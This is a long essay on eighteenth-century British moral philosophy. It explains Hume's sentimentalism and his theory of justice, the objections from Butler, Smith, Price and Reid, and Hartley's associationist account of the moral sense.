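Hume thought that the only way to escape his conclusion was to deny the second premise. A rationalist may deny it by saying that a woman who sees that she ought to return some money thereby has a motive to return it. Hume's point about truth doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that her *act* is neither true nor false. The rationalist's claim is about her judgement that she ought to return the money, and Hume has not yet shown that such a judgement can't be true or can't move her.

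Hume's own account of motivation allows another reply to his argument. He holds that learning that a fruit is sweet moves anyone who likes sweet things. Learning that an act is wrong might likewise move anyone who wants to avoid doing wrong. Reason would then discover the wrongness, and desire would supply the motive. Later in the same chapter, Hume himself distinguishes knowing virtue from conforming the will to it. So the argument from motivation is not enough by itself, and Hume also has to show that there is no wrongness for reason to discover.

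### The sapling and the murder

Hume tried to show this by elimination. In his view, reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or infers matters of fact. So if reason discovers wrongness, wrongness must be a relation or a fact.

Several philosophers, including Locke, had believed that people could demonstrate morality as they do geometry. Hume replied that only four relations can be demonstrated: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four hold between inanimate objects as well as between people. In his example, an oak drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills the oak. Like a son who murders his father, the sapling destroys what gave it existence. If the wrongness of the murder lay in that relation, the sapling would be guilty too.

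The obvious reply is that the son, unlike the sapling, chose to kill. Hume answered that the son's choice is only the cause of the killing, and that here different causes have produced the same relation. This answer is weak, because a rationalist can say that the relevant relation holds between what the son intends and what he knows his father has done for him, and no tree stands in that relation to anything. Hume can hardly call intentions irrelevant, since he held that an act has no merit apart from its motive. He did challenge his opponents to name a relation that could hold only between a mind and the world outside it, and said he found one hard to imagine, but this does not prove that there is none.

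In 1751 Hume gave a better example, ingratitude, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to the *Enquiry*. When one person shows goodwill and the other returns ill will, the relation between them is contrariety. But a man who returns good for ill stands in the same relation to his enemy, and we admire him. A rationalist could define the relation more narrowly, as ill will in return for good, to exclude the forgiving man. Hume would then ask what makes this narrower relation bad, apart from our aversion to it. If the rationalist says that it breaks the rule of right, he still has to explain how we know the rule.

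That leaves matters of fact. Hume wrote that however closely you examine a deliberate murder, you will find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further thing called vice. You find the vice only when you look into yourself and notice your disapproval. He compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day located in the perceiver's mind.

A rationalist may object that Hume counts as facts only what observation and inference from causes can reveal, but the two sides dispute whether there are also moral truths of some other kind. Hume closes by observing that writers on morals start with claims about what is and slip into claims about what ought to be, and he asks them to explain the step. That is a fair request, but people who base morality on feeling need to explain it too.

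Hume also wrote that when you call an act vicious, you mean only that your nature makes you feel blame when you contemplate it. Read literally, this is open to Balguy's objection to Hutcheson, that cruelty could have been good if our nature had been different. It also suggests that two people with opposite feelings about an act do not really disagree, since each is only describing his own feelings. Hume's account of where the feeling comes from deals with the second problem better than the first.

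### Sympathy and the general point of view

Hume described moral feeling as a particular kind of pleasure or uneasiness that we get from considering someone's character in general, without regard to our own interests. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he traced it to sympathy, a term he used more broadly than pity for the process by which one person's feeling becomes another's. He compared people to strings tuned to the same pitch, so that the movement of one passes to the rest. When you notice the signs of fear in a man's face and voice, you infer that he is afraid, and the idea of his fear becomes so vivid that you begin to feel it yourself. Sympathy can also start from the causes of a feeling. Hume said that watching someone lay out the bandages and heat the irons for an operation would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

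If a landlord forgives his tenants' rent after a bad harvest, you imagine their relief, share a little of it, and think well of him. Hume thought we admire a stranger's comfortable house or fertile field in much the same way, by sharing the owner's pleasure. Hutcheson had used a fertile field to show that we don't approve of people merely because they benefit us. Hume could agree, since the pleasure we share is someone else's. He added that pleasure in a person's character feels different from pleasure in a field, as the pleasure of music differs from that of wine, and that pleasure in character leads to love or pride.

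Hume considered an objection to his own account. We sympathise more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we think the same qualities equally virtuous in England and in China. A faithful servant may arouse warmer feelings in his master than Marcus Brutus does in a reader of Roman history, but the master doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man. Hume answered that we correct our feelings for distance, just as we correct what we see. A beautiful face gives us less pleasure at twenty paces than up close, but we don't think it has become less beautiful.

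We make the correction because we could hardly talk to each other without it. If a judge rules against your brother, you will probably dislike the judge, while people he has protected from a local bully love him. You and they can discuss his character only if you all set aside your own positions and ask how he affects the people who have dealings with him. Hume called this taking a general point of view. It makes moral disagreement possible, because each speaker is now saying more than how he feels.

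It also lets Hume respond to the slaveholder who has no false beliefs about foreigners but cares less about them. When this man calls another slaveholder virtuous, he uses a word that people apply from the general point of view. The slaves' suffering counts from that point of view, since few people have more to do with a master than his slaves do. If he refuses to take it, he is only telling us whom he likes. Taking it may not change his feelings, since Hume admitted that people's passions seldom change as readily as their judgement, and that sometimes we correct only our language.

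That admission creates a difficulty for his theory. A reader may judge an ancient tyrant to be as bad as a modern one while feeling much less about him. Her verdict can't be the feeling she has, and Hume says it rests on knowing what she *would* feel if she were closer. But that knowledge comes from reflection and may leave her unmoved, so the verdict looks more like a belief than Hume allowed when he argued against the rationalists. Hume replied that what people call reason in such cases is really a calm passion that comes from taking a distant view. This is plausible for someone's steady dislike of injustice, but less so when people correct what they say without any change in what they feel.

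Another objection is that we still approve of good people who never get the chance to do good. If we approved of a generous man because we share the happiness he causes, we would stop when a tyrant threw him into a dungeon. Hume agreed that "Virtue in rags is still virtue". He thought the imagination passes from a character to its usual effects, just as a well-planned house pleases us even if we know nobody will ever live in it. Approval therefore depends on what a character tends to do, so Hume differs from anyone who judges each act by adding up its results.

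### What nature supplies

Hume thought it absurd that people are born with a separate instinct for each duty. He argued that the number of duties is practically infinite and that infants show no sign of knowing a complete code of ethics. He also thought that a few principles usually produce the great variety found in nature, so he looked for a few behind morality.

Hutcheson would have agreed with much of this, since his moral sense responds to one thing, benevolence. But he believed that we need a special sense to have the idea of approval. Hume still spoke of a moral sense, but explained most of what it does by sympathy, which also makes people catch each other's fears and admire each other's houses. On his account, people are born able to share feelings and to take the kind of pleasure we call approval, but without a list of things to approve of.

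Hume thought moral feeling was so deeply rooted that only disease or madness could remove it, and he claimed that no nation, nor any single person in one, had ever been wholly without it. Yet in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, he denied that people have any natural love of mankind as such. He thought the misery of another creature, human or animal, affects us when something brings it close. On this view, nature does not give us the motive Hutcheson admired most, a wish for everyone's happiness. So "innate moral sense" describes Hume's view less well than Hutcheson's, and it fits worst in the case of justice.

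### Justice as an invention

Hume called a virtue artificial if we approve of it because of a practice that people have set up. His main example is justice, by which he meant mostly respect for property, and he gave similar accounts of promise-keeping and loyalty to governments.

Hume held that an act gets its merit from its motive. We blame a father who neglects his child, for example, because the neglect shows a lack of affection. This makes it hard to explain why a man should repay a loan. "Because it is honest" will satisfy someone raised to be honest, but if repayment is good only because of its motive, and the motive is simply the wish to do what is good, the explanation is circular. Some other motive must have made repayment good in the first place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* lists this as the circle argument.

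Hume looked for that motive in human nature and could not find it. Self-interest, left to itself, is the source of most dishonesty. Kindness to the lender gives the borrower no motive to repay if the lender is an enemy, a miser who will never use the money, or a libertine whom it will harm, or if the borrower's own family needs it more. The public interest is too remote to move most people when they pay their bills. It also gives no motive in a case much like the secret deposit, where the lender wants to be repaid secretly to hide his wealth, because secret repayment sets no example and the public has no interest in it. Yet Hume supposed that no moralist would say the borrower no longer had to repay.

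In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume argued that our first ideas of right and wrong follow our affections, so we blame anyone who puts a stranger before his family. People with only this untaught morality would even side with a man who wants to keep a dead friend's money for his own children. Such a morality makes it harder for people to live together. Hume concluded that people acquire the sense of justice through education and convention.

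The remedy comes from self-interest informed by some understanding. Possessions are scarce and easy to carry off, but each person can see that he will do better by leaving other people's goods alone, provided that they leave his. This requires no promise, just as two men can row a boat together without promising each other to pull. Words such as "property" and "theft" have meaning only after this practice has begun. To support this theory, Hume argued that nobody would have thought of property if everyone loved strangers as much as themselves, or if nature supplied all goods as freely as air. In the *Enquiry* he added that shipwreck survivors commit no crime when they seize whatever will save them, regardless of who owned it.

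Hume thought self-interest explains why people set up the rules, but he returned to sympathy to explain why they think it wrong to break them. When we hear of a theft that doesn't affect us, we share the uneasiness of the people the thief endangers, and this uneasiness is our disapproval. We then extend the rule to our own conduct. Parents and politicians strengthen the feeling, but Hume, like Hutcheson, thought they could not have created it from nothing.

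### Repaying the miser

Hume says that when a good man restores a great fortune to a miser or a seditious bigot, the man acts justly but the public is worse off. If we approve of justice because it is useful, we seem to have no reason to approve of his act.

Hume thought that the usefulness of justice belongs to the practice as a whole. *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice* compares benevolence to a wall, which grows with every stone added, and justice to a vault, in which each stone would fall without the support of the others. A meal does a hungry family good whatever the neighbours are doing, whereas repaying a single debt may do no good by itself. When people generally repay their debts, everyone can lend, trade and plan.

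Suppose, using invented figures, that a town is 10,000 units of happiness better off when nearly everyone repays their debts than when nobody does, and that giving the bigot his fortune makes it 50 units worse off. Hutcheson's case for complete bans applies here, because debtors left to decide which lenders deserved repayment would judge badly, and the town would soon lose the 10,000 units. It should keep the strict rule and accept the loss of 50.

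This is a good argument for having the rule but, as with the secret deposit, a weaker one for obeying it when nobody would know. A secret defaulter would save the town 50 without affecting the 10,000. General honesty survives many undetected frauds, whereas a vault may collapse when a mason removes one stone.

Hume can explain why the secret debtor still feels bound. General rules extend our feelings beyond the cases that first produced them, and early training can make honesty almost as firm as an instinct. That settles where the feeling comes from, but Hume's theory of justice leaves it rather open whether the debtor is right to obey that feeling.

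### What each part contributes

In the appendix on moral sentiment, Hume argues that reason shows us what an act or character trait tends to bring about. A feeling he calls humanity, a concern for people's happiness and a resentment of their misery, makes us prefer useful tendencies to harmful ones.

One of Hume's examples in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* is giving money to beggars. People naturally praise it because it seems to relieve distress, but when they come to believe that it encourages idleness, they begin to regard it as a weakness. Hume may have been wrong about beggars, but the example shows what reason and feeling each contribute. Only reasoning could have told people the effects of almsgiving, and their feelings about it changed in response. Without reasoning, they would have gone on admiring it. They also could never have seen any merit in repaying a miser,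 because the good done by the general practice of repaying debts isn't visible in a single repayment.

An observer who felt no concern for anyone could trace every effect of almsgiving and know exactly which policy caused more misery, but he would have no objection to it.

Humanity seems much like the love of mankind whose existence Hume had denied eleven years before. L. A. Selby-Bigge, the editor of Hume's *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*, observed that the later work passes over the mechanism of sympathy. Hume may have changed his mind or just wanted a more readable book. The two positions are compatible if humanity is only a mild preference for other people to do well, which we notice when we have nothing at stake.

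Hume argued that the moral verdict belongs to feeling because it comes after reasoning has established the facts. A geometer reasons from the known properties of a triangle to one he did not know, but someone deciding whether to help his brother or his benefactor has to know all the circumstances first, and then nothing remains to find out. Oedipus didn't know that the man he killed was his father, and we excuse him for it. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed, so when we condemn him we are not pointing out a fact that he missed. A rationalist will answer that something did remain to find out, which duty was the stronger, and that Hume has assumed there is no such fact.

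His argument about ends is harder to answer. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy, and if you ask why he wants that, he will say sickness is painful. But he can give no reason for hating pain. Reasons have to stop at something people want for its own sake. If Hume is right, a utilitarian needs a feeling before he can begin, because adding up happiness cannot show him that anyone's happiness matters.

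For Hume, as for Hutcheson, feeling and reasoning do different jobs and so cannot contradict each other. When an argument seems to defeat a feeling, it has revealed new facts, and a new feeling has replaced the old one. This often happens, but a man convinced that alms do harm may still feel that it is cruel to walk past a beggar. In Hume's terms, he has two feelings, and the one he would have from the general point of view should decide his judgement.

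### The people of Fourli

If everyone's moral feelings come from the same human nature, Hume has to explain why nations disagree about morals. Hutcheson had blamed mistaken beliefs and narrow affections. In *A Dialogue*, published with the *Enquiry*, Hume gave a traveller named Palamedes the best evidence he could find against a common source of moral feeling.

Palamedes describes a country called Fourli, whose most admired citizen, Alcheic, has married his sister, courted a male student, killed his own child and joined in murdering a friend who had once saved his life. He finally hangs himself, and people generally applaud him for it. The narrator says that such customs are scarcely compatible with human nature. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the Greeks, along with the killing of Julius Caesar. The narrator responds by describing the French as an Athenian would see them.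 They make love to their friends' wives, fight to the death over a joke, and boast of their devotion to a king who oppresses them. Palamedes is delighted, because he thinks both descriptions prove that moral judgements rest mainly on fashion, custom and law.

The narrator replies that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone flows south because the ground slopes differently, though both rise in the same mountains and gravity moves them both. He says that people everywhere praise qualities for being useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others. An Athenian father who exposed his baby would have said that he loved it and thought death a lesser evil than the poverty it would inherit. Caesar's assassins wanted to recover public liberty. Frenchmen defend duelling by saying that it makes people polite.

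Circumstances also change what is useful. Nations at war prize courage above gentler virtues. Luxury that would ruin a Swiss may encourage industry in a Frenchman. In countries where men and women spend their days together, people value wit and charm more and strict fidelity less.

To explain moral disagreement and not merely redescribe it, Hume, like Hutcheson, needs evidence that is independent of what people approve of. The claim about courage could turn out false, because anyone can find out whether a nation is at war without asking what it admires. The explanation of duelling is much weaker, because defenders of duelling say that it produces good manners but may have thought of this after they came to admire duellists. Hume's four categories are also so broad that almost any admired quality will fit one of them, since whatever people admire is agreeable to them for that very reason.

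Palamedes makes nearly this objection at the end, citing two men who were generally admired in their own times. The Greek philosopher Diogenes indulged himself shamelessly in public, while the French writer Blaise Pascal denied himself innocent pleasures in private and tried to be indifferent to his closest relations. The narrator answers that an experiment that succeeds in air will not always succeed in a vacuum, and that superstition and philosophical enthusiasm had taken both men out of ordinary life. The narrator could have said that Pascal's admirers thought self-denial useful because they expected God to reward it. By setting these cases aside, he admits that people can admire a way of life that his principles do not explain.

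Hume also claimed that sounder reasoning and wider experience can correct mistaken moral conclusions. This is believable where the mistake is about consequences. He thought the ancients would have stopped praising assassination if someone had proved how much harm it does. But he describes French gallantry as a choice between domestic happiness and the pleasures of free company, two goods that are hard to have together. An Athenian and a Parisian might agree about how much of one a nation must give up to get the other, and still disagree about whether it was worth it.

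## Butler, Price, Smith and Reid, 1736–1788: what usefulness leaves out

Hutcheson thought that we approve of people for wanting others to be happy, and Hume thought that we approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable to someone. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, and Adam Smith, Hume's friend, replied that people condemn treachery and violence without first considering how much happiness is at stake. Richard Price, a Welsh minister, and Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, objected instead that to approve of an act is to perceive or judge something about it, and that the feeling only accompanies the judgement.

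### What everyone professes

In *Dissertation II. Of the Nature of Virtue* (1736), Butler argued that everyone has a faculty that approves some actions and condemns others. Like Hutcheson, he pointed out that people resent an injury but not an accident that hurts just as much. He added that nobody confuses an injury with a just punishment. Butler didn't mind whether people called this faculty conscience, moral reason or moral sense. He thought it probably involved both the understanding and the heart.

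Butler thought that everyone knew in general what virtue consists in, though philosophers had long argued about it. The standard, he wrote, is what "all ages and all countries have made profession of in public", namely justice, truthfulness and regard for the common good. Every man you meet at least pretends to have these qualities, and the basic laws of every state are meant to enforce them.

Butler appealed to what people profess because what they do would have been poor evidence for him. Selby-Bigge pointed out in *British Moralists* (1897) that even a satirist such as Mandeville relies on a standard of this kind, because anyone who exposes sham virtue must assume there is real virtue for it to imitate. A cheat who takes care to look honest shows that he knows what honesty is and that other people value it.

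It doesn't follow that he knows honesty is right. As Locke had pointed out, even a swindler has a reason to praise honesty. A town full of swindlers would publicly profess the same values as a town of honest men. What people profess is therefore rather weak evidence that they have a faculty that tells them what is right, though it is good evidence of what their neighbours demand of them.

The professions are also vague. Greeks and Romans professed justice and kept slaves, and people who left unwanted babies in the fields could have professed as much regard for the common good as anyone else. Butler's standard, like W. D. Ross's later list, contains several duties that can conflict, and public professions do not rank them. A witness who could save his town by lying under oath cannot decide by looking at what people praise, because everyone praises both truthfulness and saving the town. Butler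 thought people should pursue the common good only within the bounds of truthfulness and justice, but he needed a separate argument for that.

Butler believed that God gave people their moral faculty. A reader who does not believe this learns from the universal standard only what human beings are like.

### Stealing for someone else's benefit

In sermons he published some years before the *Dissertation*, Butler saw no possible conflict between conscience and benevolence. By 1736 he thought it a terrible mistake to suppose that virtue consists only in promoting happiness. He warned that some of the most shocking cases of murder, perjury and persecution might not seem likely to cause more misery than happiness.

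Butler supported this with three imaginary cases. In one, a man takes the fruit of someone's labour by fraud or force and gives it to a third person, who will enjoy it enough to make up for the owner's loss and annoyance. Butler gave no figures, but suppose a weaver would get 50 units of happiness from a piece of cloth and losing it would also cause him 20 units of vexation. The person who receives it gets 70. The sum is

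70 − (50 + 20) = 0.

Butler stipulated that taking the cloth would have no other bad consequences. If benevolence were the whole of virtue, we would have no reason to care whether the man took it. Butler thought taking it would surely be wrong.

In another case, two men compete for something that would benefit them equally. A stranger who helped one of them win would be impertinent, but a friend of that man, or someone he had once helped, would act well by taking his side. In Butler's last case, a man gains as much from an injustice as everyone else loses. People do not normally blame a man for preferring his own satisfaction to someone else's equal satisfaction, as when he takes the last good seat. If injustice were wrong only because it causes more misery than happiness, the unjust man would be as innocent as the one who took the seat.

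Hume has a good answer to Butler's case of the two competitors. He judges characters by their usual effects, and a man who cared no more for his benefactor than for a stranger would be a poor friend to anyone. The general usefulness of friendship and gratitude has already shaped the feelings we bring to the case, even if we set that usefulness aside as Butler tells us to.

The case of the stolen cloth is harder for a utilitarian to answer. Hutcheson could repeat his argument for complete bans, and Hume could add that general rules extend our dislike of theft to thefts that do no harm. This explains why the theft seems wrong to us. But if the stipulations hold, taking the cloth is no worse than leaving it under Hutcheson's rule, and if the receiver would get 71 units, the man ought to take it. A utilitarian could say that the holder of the secret deposit judges badly because he wants the money,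 but could not say this of Butler's thief, who wants nothing for himself.

Butler doubted that there are many such thieves. He thought that people who claim to do good by unjust means are nearly always acting from ambition or party spirit, often without knowing it. He also thought that people see too little of the future to know what will make the world happier. A utilitarian can accept both points as reasons for following strict rules.

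Butler also conceded that God might care about nothing except happiness. In that case, God would have given us our horror of fraud and violence because he foresaw that creatures with such feelings would be happier than creatures with only a general benevolence. Butler insisted that fraud and violence would still be wrong *for us*, since God made us to condemn them. If so, we have the moral faculty because it promotes happiness, but we use it to condemn fraud without considering happiness.

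This concession weakens Butler's position more than he seems to have noticed. Someone certain that a particular theft would make the world happier could ask why he should not serve God's purpose directly. Butler replied that the happiness of the world is the business of its "lord and the proprietor", and that we don't know what we are doing when we promote it in ways God has not directed. That is a strong reply to people who are guessing at the consequences, but it doesn't apply to someone who knows them, as Butler's own example supposes.

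### The chest of drawers

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith agreed with Hume that every quality we approve of would prove, on the strictest examination, to be useful or agreeable either to the person who has it or to others. But he denied that this is the main reason we approve of them. If it were, he said, we would praise a man for the same reason we praise a chest of drawers.

Hume had already answered this in his *Treatise* by distinguishing pleasure in a person's character from pleasure in a useful object. Smith's other arguments are better. One is that people admired the higher parts of mathematics long before anyone pointed out their uses, and mathematicians talked about usefulness mainly to answer people who had no taste for the subject and called it useless. Another concerns the first Brutus, who had his own sons executed for conspiring against Rome. This was useful to Rome,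 but Smith thought that people admire Brutus more for managing to see his sons as any Roman citizen would.

Smith also imagined a person who grew up with no human company. He might be pleased with his prudence and annoyed by his folly, much as he might like a well-made machine and dislike a clumsy one. But he would not feel shame or guilt, because these require the idea of someone else judging him. Usefulness alone does not explain this difference, though Hume could reply that his account also needs other people, since we learn to see ourselves through sympathy with them.

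Smith thought philosophers overrate usefulness because they consider actions in the abstract. When they ask why people condemn cruelty, they think of cruelty in general rather than a particular victim, so they have nobody to sympathise with and notice only its bad effects. This is shrewd, but looking only at particular cases can also mislead people. Hume's almsgiver sees the beggar in front of him and may miss the harm that almsgiving does in general.

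### Sharing the resentment of the injured

Smith's own explanation of why we condemn injustice starts with resentment. When one man injures another, a bystander imagines himself in each man's place. He can't share the attacker's motive, but he does share the victim's anger, and these two responses together form our sense that the attacker deserves punishment. The bystander has to be impartial, and Smith thought that a man judges his own conduct by imagining how such a spectator would see it.

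A runner in a race may strain as hard as he can to beat his rivals, and the spectators will happily let him put his own success above anyone else's. But if he jostles a rival or throws him down, they turn against him. To them the rival matters as much as he does, and they can't sympathize with the self-love that made him do it.

This explains Butler's cases without adding up happiness. Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* says that no impartial spectator can go along with a man who takes what is useful to his neighbour merely because it would be equally or more useful to himself. The weaver whose stolen cloth goes to a stranger also has something to resent, but the thief is not selfish, so Smith would have to find the bad motive in the thief's disregard for the weaver.

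In Smith's account, resentment explains why people may use force against injustice but not against ingratitude. A man who won't help his old benefactor is odious, but he has done nobody any positive harm. Murder is worse than theft, and theft is worse than breaking a contract, because losing what we have is a greater evil than missing what we expected, and the victim resents it more.

The secret deposit is harder for Smith to explain, because the daughter has never heard of the money and so resents nothing. Smith can say that the spectator feels the resentment she would feel if she knew.

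Smith agreed that society would collapse without justice, and he thought that nature had given people resentment to protect it. But he warned against confusing a thing's purpose with its cause. A watchmaker designs the wheels of a watch to tell the time, but a spring makes them turn. Resentment likewise preserves society, though the resentful person has no such aim. Someone who goes to court over a stolen guinea wants that guinea back and isn't thinking about the safety of his whole fortune. Smith observed that almost everyone hates fraud, but few people have ever considered whether society could survive it.

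Smith noticed how people come to appeal to the public interest in moral arguments. When young men mock the rules of morality to show off, their elders are indignant at once. Saying only that such conduct is hateful seems weak to them, so they look for another argument and say that society would fall apart if everyone behaved that way. On this view, people often give usefulness as their reason when it is an afterthought.

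Like Smith, Hume explained our condemnation of theft by sympathy, and he never claimed that each of us thinks about the survival of society when we hear of a robbery. But Hume thought the observer shares the victim's suffering, whereas Smith thought the observer also shares the victim's resentment. Lightning and an arsonist may leave a family equally frightened and poor, but the family can resent only the arsonist. Hume can explain the difference by saying that arson reveals a dangerous character, while lightning has no character. Smith's appeal to resentment is closer to what the family would say.

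### The sentinel and the murderer

Smith gave the example of a sentinel whom the laws of war condemn to death for falling asleep at his post, because his carelessness might have destroyed the whole army. Smith thought that this severity may often be necessary, and for that reason just, but that a humane person has to make an effort to approve of it. Such a person sees the sentinel as an unfortunate victim and would be glad to save him. The same person applauds when a court hangs an ungrateful murderer, and if the murderer escapes, calls on God to punish him in the next world. Smith concluded that the approval must have a different source in each case.

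Butler had made a similar point with the example of a man who catches the plague through some innocent action. If people left him to die so that the infection would not spread, no one would say he deserved it, even if everyone agreed it was for the best. People evidently distinguish what someone deserves from what is good for society.

The sentinel is also a problem for Smith. If punishment rests on resentment, and the sentinel provokes little, it is hard to see how his execution can be just. Carrasco and Vidueira Mociño (2025), in *El caso del centinela*, report that the philosopher D. D. Raphael called the case an exception to Smith's theory and thought Smith should have called the execution useful but not just. Paganelli and Simon, in *Crime and Punishment* (2022), emphasise that Smith based punishment on sentiment, in opposition to writers such as Bentham, and think this explains his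 lack of conviction about the sentinel.

Carrasco and Vidueira Mociño argue that the case is not an exception. The sentinel's only job was to stay awake, and by neglecting it he showed too little regard for everyone who relied on him. In Smith's view, concern for the public is made up of concern for the individuals in it, so the spectator can resent the sentinel's negligence on their behalf.

This makes Smith consistent, but the sentinel's case is then no longer evidence against Hume. If the sentinel deserves to die, though less obviously than the murderer does, his case doesn't contrast usefulness with desert.

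A better example for Smith comes from his lectures, which Carrasco and Vidueira Mociño also cite. A law once punished the export of wool with death, because people believed the country's wealth depended on the wool trade. The authorities could not find informers or juries to enforce it, since nobody would agree to kill a man for something so innocent in itself. Believing the penalty was useful was not enough to make people carry it out.

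Hume could explain much of this. In his theory we approve or disapprove of people's characters, and a murderer has a far more dangerous character than a tired soldier or a wool merchant. The two executions may therefore be equally useful and still arouse different feelings. But Smith's wish to see the dead murderer punished is harder to explain by usefulness, since punishment after death protects nobody and the living cannot see it. Hume could treat the wish as a habit of indignation that persists after it has stopped doing any good. He would then have to regard it as a mistake, which he would probably have accepted.

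He would find it harder to dismiss the opposite case, in which a judge hangs an innocent man whom everyone else believes to be guilty. The hanging deters criminals just as well as a deserved one. Judges who were free to do this would eventually do dreadful harm, so there should be a firm rule against it. But if the man's innocence stays secret and the judge never does this again, usefulness gives us no reason to object to the hanging, yet almost everyone still objects to it.

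### Price: seeing that an act is right

Price published his *Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* in 1758. According to the encyclopedia entry *Price, Richard (1723–1791)*, he thought the only debatable issue in morals was which faculty tells us what is right, not which actions are right. In *How Do We Know What's Right?*, an abridgement of the *Review*, he answers that it is the understanding.

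Price and Hutcheson both held that right and wrong are simple ideas, which we can define only with synonyms, and that we perceive them immediately. Price also thought reasons have to come to an end, so there must be some actions we approve of without any further reason. Hutcheson had inferred that because the ideas of right and wrong are simple, they must come from a sense. Price rejected this inference because he thought the understanding can supply simple ideas of its own.

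Price argued that a sense is passive. Something affects it and produces a sensation, but the sense can't identify the sensation or its cause. Nor can one sense judge the objects of another, since the eye can't perceive harmony or the ear colour. Yet we compare sounds with colours, count them and notice that they differ. Price concluded that some power above the senses must do this, and that it gives us ideas such as number, identity and cause.

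Price then compared right and wrong to equality. When we look at two equal lines, we are sure that they really are equal and that any mind that perceived them would see it. He thought we see the rightness of gratitude in the same way. In his view, pleasure and disgust usually accompany our moral perceptions, but only as their "effects and concomitants", like the pleasure a mathematician gets from discovering a truth.

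Hume had compared vice to colours and sounds. Price replied that a sensation can't belong to an action, and that, strictly speaking, calling a body coloured is as absurd as calling a sound square. If "right" named a sensation, he argued, it would be absurd to call any action right, and plainly it isn't. This argument won't persuade anyone who sides with Hume, because people call grass green without absurdity even if its greenness depends on their eyes.

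Price's argument from error is stronger. He said that if right and wrong were sensations, nobody could be mistaken about them, since one sensation is as real as another. Hutcheson could answer that people go wrong about the facts, and Hume that they go wrong when they judge from their own position and forget the general point of view. Neither answer covers a people who know the facts, take the general point of view and still feel approval for something wicked. Price can say that they are mistaken, but he can't provide a way to find out which side has made the mistake, whereas anyone who doubts that two lines are equal can measure them.

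*Topics Worth Investigating*, a set of study questions on Price, quotes an argument of Smith's against this kind of view. Smith held that nothing can please us for its own sake except through immediate feeling. He concluded that, because virtue pleases us for its own sake, feeling and not reason must attach us to it. Price could agree that this pleasure is a feeling but deny that it is the same thing as approval. He asked whether a purely intelligent being that could obtain happiness would not approve of securing it for itself. But a being that can be happy presumably has feelings, so the example doesn't show what understanding alone could approve of.

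In a thesis on Price, Nesseler counts him as an intuitionist in the present-day sense. Such an intuitionist holds that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, that people can discover them by a rational capacity, and that facts about what is good are not just natural facts under another name. This view is compatible with utilitarianism, because the understanding might perceive a single moral truth, that we ought to produce as much happiness as possible. A defender of Butler therefore still needs the example of the stolen cloth to argue against utilitarianism.

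### Reid: approval as a judgement

Reid was willing to speak of a moral sense, provided people understood that every sense is a power of judging its objects. Fieser (2001), in *Moral Reason versus Moral Feeling*, quotes this claim from Reid's *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). On this view, sight gives you a sensation and also lets you judge that the wall is white. Hume had made the moral sense a power of feeling without judging, which Reid called an abuse of a word.

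Reid thought that Hume had abused several other words too. "Approval" ordinarily covers both a judgement and a feeling, so readers agree when Hume says that morality is a matter of approval. Hume then tells them that approval is a kind of pleasure, which also sounds right because pleasure is part of what the word suggests. They end up accepting that morality is only a feeling, without having seen an argument that approval involves no judgement.

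Reid also insisted that reporting a feeling is different from judging an action. Suppose a neighbour tells you that a magistrate acted well in a case. You can disagree with her by pointing to something the magistrate did. If she tells you only that his decision gave her a pleasant feeling, you can't contradict her without accusing her of lying or of not knowing her own mind.

Fieser replies on Hume's behalf that ordinary language doesn't favour Reid either. People say they "judge" that blue curtains look worse than green ones, though that judgement mostly expresses how they feel, and nobody says "I deduce that it is wrong for Smith to kill Jones." Moral words seem to involve both judgement and feeling, much as Butler thought.

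Hume can answer Reid's point about disagreement by appealing to the general point of view. But then the neighbour's verdict is a judgement about what an unbiased observer would feel, which is different from having the feeling.

An officer who must confirm the sleeping sentinel's sentence may have confirmed so many sentences that he no longer feels anything about them. If he still thinks this one is right, Reid describes his state of mind better than Hume does.

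## Hartley, Paley, Bentham and Mill, 1749–1863: moral feeling as something acquired

Hutcheson, Butler and Reid disagreed about what conscience is, but they all believed it is part of human nature. Other writers held that people acquire their moral feelings in childhood and then forget how they got them. They explained this by association, in which a feeling first caused by one thing attaches to another that regularly accompanies it. John Gay, an English clergyman, had suggested that association could explain all pleasures and pains except bodily ones. The physician David Hartley heard of the idea, worked on it for about eighteen years, and published the result as *Observations on Man, His Frame, His Duty, and His Expectations* (1749).

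### The miser and the moral sense

Hartley's clearest example was the love of money, since nobody supposes that babies are born loving money. A child notices that money gets him things he enjoys, and that people give special attention to anyone who has it. Each time this happens, a little of the pleasure attaches to the money itself. After enough repetitions, he wants money more than many of the things it buys, and he will choose a coin over an immediate treat. In some old people this desire absorbs nearly all the others, and they treat money as if it were happiness.

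Hartley thought that the love of money would overwhelm everyone's other desires if nothing held it back. But wanting particular things makes us spend, we learn from illness and death how little money can do, and someone eager for fame or learning has little attention left for avarice. Hartley called such checks counter-associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his theory, a sane mind keeps dissolving old connections as well as forming new ones.

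He thought moral approval grows in the same way. Suppose a girl has an uncle who always brings the present he promised. She loves the presents, then the uncle, and then his reliability. Years later she hears that a stranger in another country made a great sacrifice to keep a promise, and she admires him without thinking of presents.

Hartley listed six sources of the moral sense. One is teaching: adults tell children that virtue is noble and beautiful and that vice is shameful, and children come to attach the feelings they already have about those words to the conduct. Children also find that kindness is returned and that greed makes them ill. The other four sources are the benefits we get from other people's virtues, the orderliness that makes virtue pleasing in the way other beautiful things are, hopes and fears about the next life, and the contemplation of God. In Hartley's account, the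 feelings from all six blend until nobody can tell them apart.

This is a strong answer to Hutcheson, who had shown that approving of an act is different from expecting to gain by it. Hartley could agree, because on his account approval becomes disinterested even though it grows out of self-interested pleasures. A kind man will endure pain for someone else without expecting any reward, even the pleasure of having helped. Hutcheson had also claimed that approval is a simple idea, but it may seem simple only because its parts have blended, as a sauce may taste like one thing to a diner who can't name the ingredients.

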